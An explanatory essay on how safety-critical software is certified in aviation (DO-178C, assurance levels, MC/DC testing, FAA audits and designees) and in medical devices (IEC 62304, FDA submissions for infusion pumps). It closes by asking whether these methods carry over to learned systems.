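# Independent certification of safety-critical software in aviation and medical devices, and whether its methods transfer to learned systems

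## What does it mean to certify software?

Certifying a product means formally finding, on the public's behalf, that it meets the safety rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does it for medical devices. In the European Union, the aviation agency EASA certifies aircraft, while private companies called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices. Medical regulators use other terms, such as clearance, approval and conformity assessment, but the process is much the same. The maker assembles evidence that the product is safe, and people who did not produce that evidence check some of it. These rules cover software that helps fly an airliner or run a medical device, and such software has forced both sectors to change what they accept as evidence.

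### Parts that wear and programs that do not

Pumps, valves and relays fail because they wear, corrode or crack. A maker that has run thousands of pumps cannot predict when a particular one will fail, but it knows roughly how often such pumps fail, and engineers can use that rate in calculations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on how the maker of an airliner may show that its systems are safe enough, includes such a calculation. Suppose two failures together would destroy the aircraft. One can go undetected, but regular checks keep the probability that it is present down to 1 in 1,000. The other happens about once in a million flight hours. If the two failures are independent, the combination occurs at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in a billion hours, which is the most the FAA allows for an event that severe.

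Software does not wear out and is easy to copy exactly, so nearly all software problems come from mistakes in design and development, as the FDA explained in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Every copy contains the same mistakes from the first day. Because programs run different instructions for different inputs, faulty instructions can go unused for years until an unusual flight or patient triggers them. They then do the same harm each time those inputs recur, without the early signs that mechanical wear can give, such as rising vibration or a slow leak.

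This invalidates the calculation above, because multiplying the probabilities only works if the failures are independent. A second pump protects an aircraft if the first wears out, but a second computer running the same program does not protect against a design fault, because the input that makes one computer fail makes the other fail at the same moment. The FAA treats any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic.

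Software is also very easy to change, which is itself a hazard. The FDA looked at 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those 242, the maker had introduced the defect by changing the software after it first went on sale.

We can still speak of a program's failure rate, because the inputs that trigger failures arrive unpredictably, but the rate is hard to measure. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous running, and Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Testing every case does not solve the problem either. The FAA notes that engineers may be unable to list all the states a complex system can be in, or may have too many tests to run.

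So regulators accept another kind of evidence, which the FAA calls development assurance. This is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. In aviation, the usual guide to that work is DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA. The FAA's *AC 20 115D*, the circular that accepts DO-178C, describes its guidance as a set of objectives, activities that would meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. An authority therefore certifies a flight computer's software using records of how a team built it and looked for mistakes, without a measured failure rate.

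Going from "they looked carefully" to "it is safe enough" takes judgement, and the reasons behind that judgement are less explicit than one might expect. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C. They repeatedly found no stated reason why meeting a particular group of objectives should be sufficient. They also reported that the committee members who wrote DO-178C agreed on nearly all the objectives but often disagreed about why each was there.

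### An altitude alert that works and does not help

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its severity is how bad the harm would be. The FAA sorts failures of an airliner's systems into five classes by severity and requires more severe failures to be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average rate per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
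| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A hypothetical cockpit unit warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The hazard is a descent into terrain with no warning. Safety engineers grade this hazard by working out what would happen if the unit failed to warn the crew. They may consider other instruments that do the same job and the chance that the crew would notice in time, so the same failure can be catastrophic in one cockpit and less severe in another. The grade determines how much evidence the software needs, through assurance levels in aviation and, in a roughly similar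 way, through risk classes in medicine.

Next the team writes a requirement, a statement of what the system must do: *the alert shall sound whenever barometric altitude falls below 1,000 feet*. A programmer writes code that compares the altitude reading with 1,000 feet. Testers feed in 1,001 feet and hear nothing, then 999 feet and hear the alert. They also test steep descents and noisy sensor readings. Every line of code traces back to the requirement, and every test passes.

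Then the aircraft approaches an airport on a plateau 5,000 feet above sea level. A barometric altimeter, set in the usual way, gives height above sea level, so the aircraft can fly into the ground there with the altimeter still reading 5,000 feet, and the alert will not sound. The program meets the requirement, but the requirement is wrong because the pilots needed a warning based on height above the ground.

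Verification is checking that a product meets its stated requirements, and the alert would pass. Validation is checking that the requirements are the right ones for the real use, and there it would fail. NASA puts the pair as whether the team built the system correctly and whether it built the right system. The FDA ties validation to "user needs and intended uses" and warns that many engineering textbooks use the two words interchangeably. (A later guidance from the FDA replaced only the 2002 document's section on factory and quality-system software, so these definitions stand.)

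In aviation, much of the validation happens before DO-178C applies. A separate safety process identifies the hazards, and systems engineers write the requirements for the software team. Holloway and Graydon found that the whole argument of DO-178C depends on those two inputs. Correct software is safe if the requirements contain everything that safety needs. Otherwise, a team can follow the guidance faithfully and correctly implement a bad requirement, as happened with the altitude alert.

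### Who checks, and who pays them

The checker closest to the developer is a colleague on the same project who did not write the item being checked. The manufacturer pays both, and they often answer to the same manager. The FDA calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and prefers an independent evaluation where possible, especially for riskier devices. It accepts evaluators from inside the company if they had no part in the design, and it admits that small firms "may need to be creative" in finding them.

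A quality department comes next. The maker pays it too, but it usually has its own managers, so a project manager with a deadline cannot simply overrule it. It mostly audits whether the team followed its plans, did the reviews it said it would do, and kept the records. It would find a missing test report for the altitude alert, but probably not the plateau.

Aviation and medical devices rely on different reviewers beyond the company's internal checks. The FAA authorises designees, who are individuals or company units, to make certification findings on its behalf. Many are salaried employees of the manufacturer whose product they examine, but they answer to the FAA for their findings. A European notified body is a separate company that the device maker chooses and pays a fee. It answers to the national authority that designated it, which can withdraw the designation.

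The regulator is the final check and answers to government and ultimately to the courts. Congress funds the FAA, largely from taxes on air travel. The FDA's device reviewers are funded partly by Congress and partly by fees that makers pay when they apply. The maker pays everyone else who checks its work. It also remains responsible for showing that its work meets the requirements, even when others check it. An aircraft maker has to show compliance before the FAA finds that the aircraft complies, and a device maker, in the FDA's words, "retains ultimate responsibility" for demonstrating that its software is validated, whoever did the validating.

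### Three kinds of independence

"Independent" can describe the person who checks the software, the organisation that employs and directs that person, or the method of checking, and a check can be independent in one of these ways without the others. The fullest treatment of this distinction comes from spaceflight. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), from the US National Research Council, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. Technical independence covers both the person and the method, while managerial and financial independence concern the organisation.

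At a minimum, independence means that the person checking the software did not write it. A colleague who had never seen the altitude code would have a fair chance of noticing a "greater than" sign where a "less than" sign belongs. Researchers have measured how many such errors second readers catch. LDRA, which sells testing tools, argues in *Aviation Software* that a suitably qualified tool can replace the second person for some checks. It also concedes that workload and reporting lines can bias a human checker's judgement, a problem that using a different person does not solve by itself.

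Organisational independence concerns who can put pressure on the people checking the software. The National Research Council takes it to mean that an outside body controls the budget and that the checkers decide what to examine, how to examine it and which problems to pursue. The council described four arrangements in use. The US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for Trident submarines and a different laboratory, with separate management and funding, check it. On the Space Shuttle, two outside contractors checked the flight software, but they took direction and funding from the same level of NASA as the developers. IBM, which wrote Shuttle software, also had an internal checking team that reported to a different part of the company from the programmers. In the weakest arrangement, the checkers work among the developers under the same manager, which the council thought could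 "only barely" count as independent.

A safety office can also be independent of a programme in management but not in funding. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided some of the funds for its checking.

The US Air Force told the council that the further its checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. A check inside the team is fast and well informed but open to peer pressure. The Air Force also believed that the mere presence of a capable outside team made developers more careful, though this was its impression of its own programmes.

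Independence of method gets less attention, but the altitude alert shows why it matters. Suppose the maker hires an outside firm with its own budget and engineers, and the firm tests the alert on the maker's flight simulator, in which all the ground is at sea level. The alert passes again, even though the tester and the organisation are both independent. For this reason, the National Research Council wanted checkers to have their own test and analysis tools. Where teams had to share tools, as they often do with compilers and simulators, the Council wanted extra tests of those tools so that they would not hide an error from both teams. NASA reports that new methods, tools and perspectives revealed problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both.

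### Systems that learn from data

Everything so far assumes that a person wrote the program. The behaviour of a learned system comes instead from numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. For example, a system might have to find the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera. No one can write rules for what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle, so engineers collect many thousands of pictures and people mark the runway in each. The engineers then set up a neural network, a long calculation that turns the numbers in a picture into an answer by multiplying and adding. The multipliers, called weights, start with arbitrary values, so the answers are useless at first.

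During training, a program runs a picture through the network, compares the answer with the human marking, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the answers are good. The engineers keep some pictures out of training. They use one portion to choose between versions and settings. Machine-learning practitioners call that portion "validation data", a term unrelated to validation in the sense above. The engineers leave another portion, the test set, untouched until the end. The share of test pictures that the network gets right is an estimate of how it will do on new pictures *of the same kind*. If nobody photographed a runway under snow, a high score is no evidence of how the network will do on snowy runways, just as the tests on the sea-level simulator were no evidence about the plateau.

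The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones. A learned system has finished training, and its weights stay fixed in service. Its maker can train a new version on data from real flights, but each version has to go through safety assurance before release. A learning system keeps changing its weights while in use. No one can examine every version of it, so any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA regards that as a matter for research.

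A frozen network resembles ordinary software in that it does not wear out, every copy is the same, and it makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same picture. But in written software, an engineer can explain how each detailed requirement follows from a broader one and point to the code that fulfils it. For a learned system, the FAA writes, "those links are broken", because a large network may consist of thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and no one can trace them to the requirements. The agency expects its existing rules, which require that a system do its job and not create unacceptable hazards, to work for learned systems too, but it does not think its existing guidance on how to show this for software is adequate.

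Certification methods developed around requirements that people write and code that other people can read. The question is whether these methods can still justify a formal finding of safety when a system learns its behaviour from data. Some checks may carry over unchanged. Others may need a substitute, such as statistical tests, mathematical proofs, or a conventional monitor that overrides the system when it leaves safe limits. A regulator then has to judge whether the substitute supports as strong a finding as the check it replaces. The question is harder to answer for general-purpose AI models, because their makers cannot list in advance all the uses that validation would need to cover.

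## How is avionics software certified, stage by stage?

The FAA approves avionics software only as part of a particular aircraft, engine or piece of equipment, so the evidence begins with the aircraft, before anyone writes code.

### From the aircraft to an assurance level

Two documents from the engineering society SAE International guide this first stage. ARP4754B covers how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A covers how to assess their safety. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on parts of ARP4754B that engineers may find unclear. This advice is not a regulatory requirement.

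A hypothetical airliner has ground spoilers, panels on top of the wings that rise after touchdown and destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. The engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could go wrong in each phase of flight, and grade the results by severity. If the spoilers stay down after landing, the aircraft needs more runway, which might count as hazardous. If they rise shortly before landing, the aircraft could fall to the ground, which is catastrophic. The worse case sets the target, so the spoilers may rise shortly before landing no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

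Next the engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches down into failures that could produce it, such as a leaking hydraulic valve, a false sensor reading or a wrong command from the spoiler computer. They assign failure rates to valves and sensors. For software, they allocate an assurance level to each subsystem, as LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* explains. A program that could raise the spoilers by itself gets level A. The designers may instead add a second device that has to agree before the spoilers move. ARP4754B then lets them develop both items to level B, provided they can show that one mistake would not defeat both.

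The one-in-a-billion figure applies to the event "spoilers deploy in flight", not to the program. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level, so a team that meets every level A objective has not shown a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Nobody may therefore enter that number in the software branch of the fault tree.

Industry tables often make this unclear. One from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists 10⁻⁹ beside level A in a "failure rate" column. But the company's handbook, *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

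DO-178C also provides no method for choosing the level, which comes from the safety assessment. Holloway and Graydon point out that if engineers wrongly assign level D to software that could destroy the aircraft, the team is more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them.

### The 71 objectives

An objective in DO-178C is a result that the maker must show, such as "source code complies with low-level requirements". The document also suggests activities for reaching each objective, but a maker may propose others to the authority. The 1992 edition introduced this flexibility when it substituted objectives for the process prescribed in the first edition, from 1982, which focused on documents and testing.

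DO-178C has 71 objectives, 43 of which concern verification. Applicants should satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Some objectives require independent checking, and published guides differ on how many.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | With independence, lower count | With independence, Rapita Systems | Structural coverage |
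| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | 33 | MC/DC, decision and statement |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | 21 | Decision and statement |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | 8 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The counts differ by three at every level from A to D, so one group of three objectives probably explains the gap. The obvious candidate is DO-178C's group of three objectives for certification liaison, meaning the maker's dealings with the authority, which Holloway and Graydon found are the same at all four levels. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* lists the DO-178C tables that call for independence, and the liaison table is not among them.

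The lower counts also add up without the liaison objectives. At level D, the two quality-assurance objectives make up the whole count. At level B, five quality-assurance objectives and 13 independent verification objectives make 18. The lower counts therefore look right, and the higher ones seem to include the liaison objectives by mistake.

DO-178C's independence requirement is modest. According to LDRA's summary of DO-248C, a companion document to the standard, a different person or a suitable tool is enough, and the checker need not work for another company or report to another manager. Someone other than the programmer must write the tests of the low-level requirements, but the programmer may write the tests of the high-level ones. Quality-assurance staff must also have the authority to ensure that the team corrects the problems they find. In the National Research Council's terms, DO-178C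 requires independence of the person but little organisational or financial independence.

### Plans, requirements and code

The team starts by writing five plans. The main one, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, describes the software and how the maker will show compliance. Rapita Systems calls it essentially a "compliance contract" with the authority. The others cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. From level C upwards, the team also writes standards for its requirements, design and code. Plans come first because an auditor can only judge whether a team followed its process if the team wrote it down beforehand. Once the authority has accepted the plans, the team has to renegotiate if it wants to change its verification methods.

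For the spoilers, the system engineers might give the software team this requirement: *the spoilers shall deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground*. The software team turns it into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do but not how. One might be: *the software shall treat the aircraft as on the ground when both main landing-gear struts are compressed, or when the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots*. (A real design would also check that the pilots had armed the spoilers and closed the throttles.) The team then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. They specify which sensors to read, how often, in what units, and what to do if a reading is missing.

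At each step the team records trace links between each requirement, the code that implements it, and the tests that check it. The team can follow these links in either direction to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

Some low-level details do not come from any system requirement, and DO-178C calls these derived requirements. For example, the designers might decide to accept a strut reading only after three samples in a row agree, so that electrical noise cannot raise the spoilers. This delays the spoilers slightly. The software team has to send the requirement to the people doing the safety assessment, because programmers cannot judge whether the delay matters on a short runway.

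Reviewers check each product against the one above it. They ask whether the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, whether they are accurate and consistent, and whether the links between the two are in place. Holloway and Graydon note that DO-178C never defines "accurate". The depth of checking depends on the level. At level D, the evidence covers the high-level requirements and the finished program, and DO-178C does not require source code review. Level C adds the low-level requirements, the software's architecture and the source code. Level B adds six objectives about whether requirements and code can be verified and suit the computer they will run on, plus a stricter measure of test coverage. Level A adds two more objectives and many more independent checks.

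Configuration management continues throughout these stages. When a set of documents or code passes review, the team freezes it as a baseline, and any later change must go through a formal process and create a new revision. The team also records the exact version of each tool it used, because a different version of a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) can produce slightly different instructions from the same source. The team needs these records to confirm that the program on the aircraft is the one that passed the tests.

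### Four tests out of eight

Testers write their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would tend to confirm only that the code does what it already does. Some tests use normal inputs, and others check whether the program handles abnormal ones, such as a strut sensor that flickers on and off. Engineers measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised, only after these tests have run.

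Level C requires statement coverage, so the tests must run every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The spoiler program contains the decision *(A and B) or C*, where A means that the left strut is compressed, B that the right strut is compressed, and C that the wheels are turning fast enough. Three conditions, each true (1) or false (0), give eight combinations. Four of them are enough for MC/DC: 110, 010, 100 and 101.

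| Condition | Pair of tests | Held constant | Outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 110 and 010 | B true, C false | True, false |
| B | 110 and 100 | A true, C false | True, false |
| C | 101 and 100 | A true, B false | True, false |

Three pairs need only four tests because two of the tests each belong to two pairs. In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

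MC/DC catches mistakes that weaker measures can miss. Suppose the programmer types *or* for *and*, giving *(A or B) or C*. A team could achieve decision coverage with tests 110 and 000, and the faulty code gives the right result for both. Test 010 exposes the mistake, because the faulty code raises the spoilers with only one strut compressed.

But full MC/DC does not prove that a decision is correct, so it is a useful check on requirements-based tests but a poor replacement for them. If the programmer misplaces the bracket and writes *A and (B or C)*, all four tests still pass. Each condition still changes the outcome by itself, so the coverage tool reports 100%. If the aircraft then lands in a crosswind on its right wheels, with the left strut still extended and the wheels turning, the spoilers are required to deploy, but the faulty code keeps them down. A tester who began from the requirement's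 words "or when the wheels are turning" would probably have tried wheel speed alone (001) and caught the error.

Its main use is to draw attention to code that no test reached. Say the spoiler program has a branch that lowers the panels when a maintenance plug is connected, and no test ran it. The testers may simply have forgotten a case, and they add it. Or the function may be necessary but missing from the requirements, in which case someone has to write the requirement and the safety assessors have to consider it. Or a programmer may have copied the branch from another aircraft's software, so that it is an unintended function and has to go. If the branch is there on purpose for use on the ground, the team must show that nothing can trigger it in flight. Writing a test just to make the gap disappear would defeat the exercise. (It would also be a much less informative exercise for a neural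 network, which performs nearly all of its arithmetic on every input.)

From level C upwards, the team must also show that the tests exercised the ways components pass data and control to one another. At level A, the team must also separately verify any machine instructions the compiler inserted that do not correspond to anything in the source code.

### When a tool does the checking

Most teams measure coverage with software tools. If a maker wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it, it has to qualify the tool under DO-330, the guidance on tools that accompanies DO-178C. This means producing evidence that the tool works as needed on that project.

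The amount of evidence needed to qualify a tool depends on what the tool could do wrong. A coverage tool might fail to report an untested line, but it cannot put an error into the flight software, so it needs only the lowest of five qualification levels. A code generator can introduce errors, so if the software is level A and nobody reviews the generator's output, the generator needs the highest level, with evidence comparable to that for the flight software.

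A qualified tool used in place of a second person may share an error with what it checks. LDRA gives the example of software generated from a model of the system. If the tests come from the same model, the code can pass them even when both are wrong about the real world. LDRA therefore recommends further checks against the requirements.

### What the auditors sample

The authority reviews the work in four audits, which the industry calls stages of involvement. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) set out when each audit should happen and which records the maker should have ready.

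| Audit | Timing | What the auditor examines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Planning | Most plans and standards are complete | The plans, the assigned assurance level, plans for qualifying tools, and whether following the plans would satisfy every objective |
| 2. Development | At least half the requirements, design and code is complete and reviewed | Requirements, design, code, trace links, review results and problem reports |
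| 3. Verification | At least half the verification and test data is complete and reviewed | Test cases, procedures and results, and coverage |
| 4. Final | The final build has passed verification | Whether the evidence is complete and matches the final build |

An auditor cannot read everything, and the FAA describes sampling as the primary means of assessing compliance. For the spoilers, an auditor might follow the wheel-speed requirement from the system requirement through the design and code to the test and its result, then ask who reviewed each item. The auditor might also check the coverage of a few modules and some quality-assurance records. If the sample fails to show that the maker met an objective, the auditor raises a *finding*. An *observation* is a suggested improvement that the maker can decline.

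Sampling suits the purpose of the audits, which is to judge whether the maker's process works. Broken trace links in a small sample suggest more elsewhere, and an audit at the halfway point leaves time to fix the cause. An auditor would find a single misplaced bracket only by luck, so the maker's own reviewers and testers have to catch such errors.

According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C* (2022), the authority also examines baselines and evidence that quality assurance has been active at the final audit. Separately, before an official flight test, an FAA inspector watches the software being loaded onto the aircraft or examines the loading records, and confirms that the part number and version are correct and that the program starts properly.

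Four audits are customary, but the number is no longer fixed. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) dropped part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility, and the 2018 version refers to the number of reviews, "if any". FAA staff can use a worksheet to decide how closely to follow a project. A project can score up to 212 points for such things as the maker's experience, the simplicity of the software and a record free of software problems. A level A project with more than 130 points gets medium involvement from the FAA, and one with fewer gets high involvement. Level D projects get low involvement whatever their score.

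### Designees

The FAA does not have enough engineers to follow every project, so it delegates much of the work to designees, many of whom work for the manufacturer. An authorised designee can carry out the audits, at a desk or on site. A designee can also sign a statement approving a version of the software for official FAA tests. The FAA can still review the work itself, and one stated purpose of its reviews is to monitor the designees.

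Up to 55 of the worksheet's 212 points depend on the designees' experience, workload, cooperation, authority and independence, and another 10 depend on how well the company's management supports them. A project with strong designees therefore tends to get less attention from the FAA. That is a sensible use of scarce staff if the scores are accurate, but the qualities that matter most, such as whether a designee would stand up to an employer, are hard for an outsider to score.

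### Why should compliance make software safe?

A maker that passes every audit has shown that it met DO-178C's objectives. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the reasoning that links meeting those objectives to safety. They presented it as an assurance case, a structured argument that sets out its claims, evidence and assumptions. They kept to DO-178C's own wording where they could and did not guess at missing reasons. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed early versions.

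The main argument turns out to be short:

1. The system requirements given to the software team include everything that safety needs.
2. The high-level software requirements faithfully refine those system requirements.
3. The program, running on its intended computer, satisfies the high-level requirements.
4. The software therefore performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

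DO-178C supplies evidence for the claims about the software requirements and the program, but must assume the claim about the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon accept that correct software is not necessarily safe, but think some critics of DO-178C have overlooked this assumption.

Most of the other objectives belong to what the two researchers call a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the evidence for the main argument. These objectives cover planning, configuration management, quality assurance and test coverage, as well as everything that level A adds to level B, including MC/DC. The developer of a level A program therefore makes the same claim about it as the developer of a level B program, but gives more reasons to believe that claim.

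The reconstruction also exposed gaps. DO-178C relies on its records being complete, but no objective directly requires anyone to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon suspect that assessors fill such gaps differently, which could explain why makers report that some approvals take far more effort than others. They also found that nobody can judge the detailed arguments in the abstract. For example, whether three kinds of evidence about the requirements are enough depends on the actual requirements and review records. This supports the FAA's practice of approving software only within a specific product. Holloway and Graydon also doubt that safety assessment and software development can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

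### The missing link to failure rates

Nobody has shown how much any of this work reduces failures. Going from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, from C to B adds seven, and from B to A adds two, along with 12 more requirements for independence. At each step, the allowed rate of the corresponding aircraft system failure falls by a factor of 100. No published measurement shows that the additions from B to A make software a hundred times less likely to fail. The DO-178C committee did not derive the levels from such measurements either. According to Holloway and Graydon, the committee disagreed most sharply about the reasons for assigning objectives to particular levels.

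Defenders of the approach point out that software has helped fly airliners since the 1980s and that faults in it have very rarely caused accidents. In one of the best-documented cases, in October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that the flight-control computers could mishandle a particular pattern of false sensor readings. They knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340.

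That is a good record, but it cannot establish a rate of one event per billion hours. Even with no events in 28 million hours, we could only rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about one per nine million hours, and that bound is roughly a hundred times too weak. It is also hard to tell what explains the record. Airliners have backup systems and trained pilots, their makers change proven designs cautiously, and there is no comparable fleet with software built another way. The A330's computers also predate DO-178C, though not its general approach.

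DO-178C allows a maker to use a program's service history as evidence. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists this among the standard's alternative methods, with separate sections on whether the earlier use is relevant and whether there has been enough of it. The need for relevance limits the use of this evidence, because years of safe flight on one aircraft may never have exposed the program to the inputs it would receive on another.

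The record best supports the argument's claim that teams following these standards usually build software that meets its requirements. On both the A330 and the Boeing 737 MAX, the software did what its requirements specified. The A330's computers failed because their designers had not provided for a certain pattern of bad data.

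## How is medical-device software certified?

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types on a keypad. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) on these pumps describes one whose software occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, a fault called key bounce. A nurse who types 10 millilitres an hour on a pump with this fault may start an infusion at 100, which can stop the patient's breathing if the drug is a strong painkiller.

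Medical regulators rely on the same kind of evidence as aviation authorities to keep such faults off the market, but leave more choices to the maker. Outside reviewers usually see the software only after the maker has finished it.

### From a hazard to a safety class

The maker starts with risk management, usually following the international standard ISO 14971. US rules require risk management but do not incorporate ISO 14971. Engineers list the ways the pump could harm someone and estimate how severe and how likely each harm would be. If a risk is too high, they change the design, add a safeguard such as an alarm or, as a last resort, put a warning in the manual. They then check that the measure works and creates no new hazard. They continue managing risks after the pump goes on sale, as complaints and accident reports come in.

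ISO 14971 lets each maker set its own limits for acceptable risk, whereas aviation has a common limit of one catastrophic event in a billion hours. Two makers of similar pumps can therefore set different limits, and a reviewer has to judge whether those limits are reasonable.

To handle key bounce, the software could ignore a second press within a few thousandths of a second of the first. The pump could also store a table of usual doses for each drug and flag an entry of 100. Each safeguard becomes a software requirement, with tests.

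A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how the maker develops and maintains the software. It has three safety classes. *Towards the Trustworthy Development of Active Medical Devices* (2017) places a kidney dialysis machine in class C. A pump that delivers strong drugs would normally be in class C too.

| Class | Worst harm the software could contribute to | Main work required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | No injury | Development plan, requirements, system tests, control of changes, problem records |
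| B | Injury that is not serious | All of the above, plus a software architecture and tests of the parts separately and together |
| C | Serious injury or death | All of the above, plus a detailed design and stricter acceptance criteria for each unit |

A unit is a piece of software that the engineers do not divide further. The stricter criteria for class C include proper fault handling and a starting value for every variable.

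When engineers choose the class, they must assume that the software will fail, so the class depends on the severity of the harm and on any safeguards outside the software. A separate mechanical valve that limits the flow, for example, could lower the class. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, complains that manufacturers often misread this assumption as a claim about how likely failure is. The reasoning is the same as in aviation, where nobody may enter a failure rate for software in a fault tree.

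*Assessing Support for Industry Standards in Reference Medical Software Architectures* (2021) counted 127 quality requirements in IEC 62304. One of them, which applies to every safety class, is that the maker must evaluate and approve each request to change software already on sale. This requirement is sensible because about four in five software recalls in the FDA's figures from the 1990s came from such changes.

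Makers still use the standard's 2006 edition, with an amendment from 2015. The committee withdrew one attempt at a second edition around the start of 2022. It received nearly 1,500 comments on a new draft in 2025 and, according to the Johner Institute's July 2026 update, was about to circulate another draft. The second edition may not come out until 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft replaces class A with level I, and classes B and C with level II. People working on the standard are discussing how makers could keep the distinction between B and C within level II.

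### Testing the pump on nurses

A pump can meet its specification and still cause a nurse to make a dangerous mistake. Suppose the screen has a field for the patient's weight but doesn't clearly show that the unit is kilograms. A nurse who enters 150 for a patient weighing 150 pounds (68 kilograms) will give 2.2 times the intended dose.

Makers look for such traps through usability engineering (the standard is IEC 62366). They watch people use early versions and revise the design. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps also recommends a final study to confirm the design. Nurses, or patients if the pump is for home use, carry out critical tasks in realistic conditions while observers record their mistakes.

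These studies are small. The FDA's human factors guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If one nurse in ten would make a mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once among 15 nurses is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If one in a hundred would make it, the chance is 14%. Studies of this size are good for finding confusing screens but will miss most rare slips.

### The FDA's routes to market

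The FDA sorts devices by risk into classes I, II and III, which are separate from the software classes. Most hospital infusion pumps are in class II and reach the market through a 510(k), a notification named after a section of US law. The maker compares its pump with a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on sale. If the two have the same intended use but different technology, the maker must show that the new pump is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. According to RAPS's *Tired of Problems with Infusion Pumps*, this comparison replaces extensive clinical data.

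The De Novo route is for a new device that has no predicate but poses only low or moderate risk. Its maker has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective, given suitable controls. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and later makers can use the device as a predicate.

Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to class III devices. The maker must provide evidence of the device's own safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials, and the FDA normally inspects the factory. An infusion pump takes this route if it is part of a class III system.

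The maker must meet its duties again when it changes the software. The FDA expects most changes to infusion pumps to need a new 510(k), unless it has already authorised them under a predetermined change control plan.

### What the FDA reviewer reads

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced. Enhanced documentation is for devices in which a software fault could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. A forehead thermometer needs only the basic level, while hospital ventilators and, in general, infusion pumps need the enhanced one. The maker has to judge the risk before counting any safeguards, so a mechanical valve that might lower a pump's class under IEC 62304 does not lower its documentation level.

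| Evidence | Basic | Enhanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software description, risk management file, requirements and architecture diagrams | Submitted | Submitted |
| Detailed design | Kept by the maker | Submitted |
| Development and maintenance practices | Summary, or a declaration of conformity to IEC 62304 | Summary and full maintenance plans, or a declaration |
| System tests | Full procedures and reports | Full procedures and reports |
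| Unit and integration tests | Summary | Full procedures and reports |
| Version history and list of known faults | Submitted | Submitted |

The maker writes the declaration of conformity itself. It may also release software with known faults if it explains why leaving them is acceptable.

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a webinar for device makers, shows how reviewers use these documents. The FDA no longer asks for a separate table of trace links. A reviewer takes a safeguard from the risk assessment and looks for the matching requirement and test. For key bounce, the reviewer should find the hazard, a requirement to ignore repeated presses, and a report that the test passed. "We're not looking at source code," an FDA policy analyst told one questioner, though reviewers can ask for more information if the documents raise doubts.

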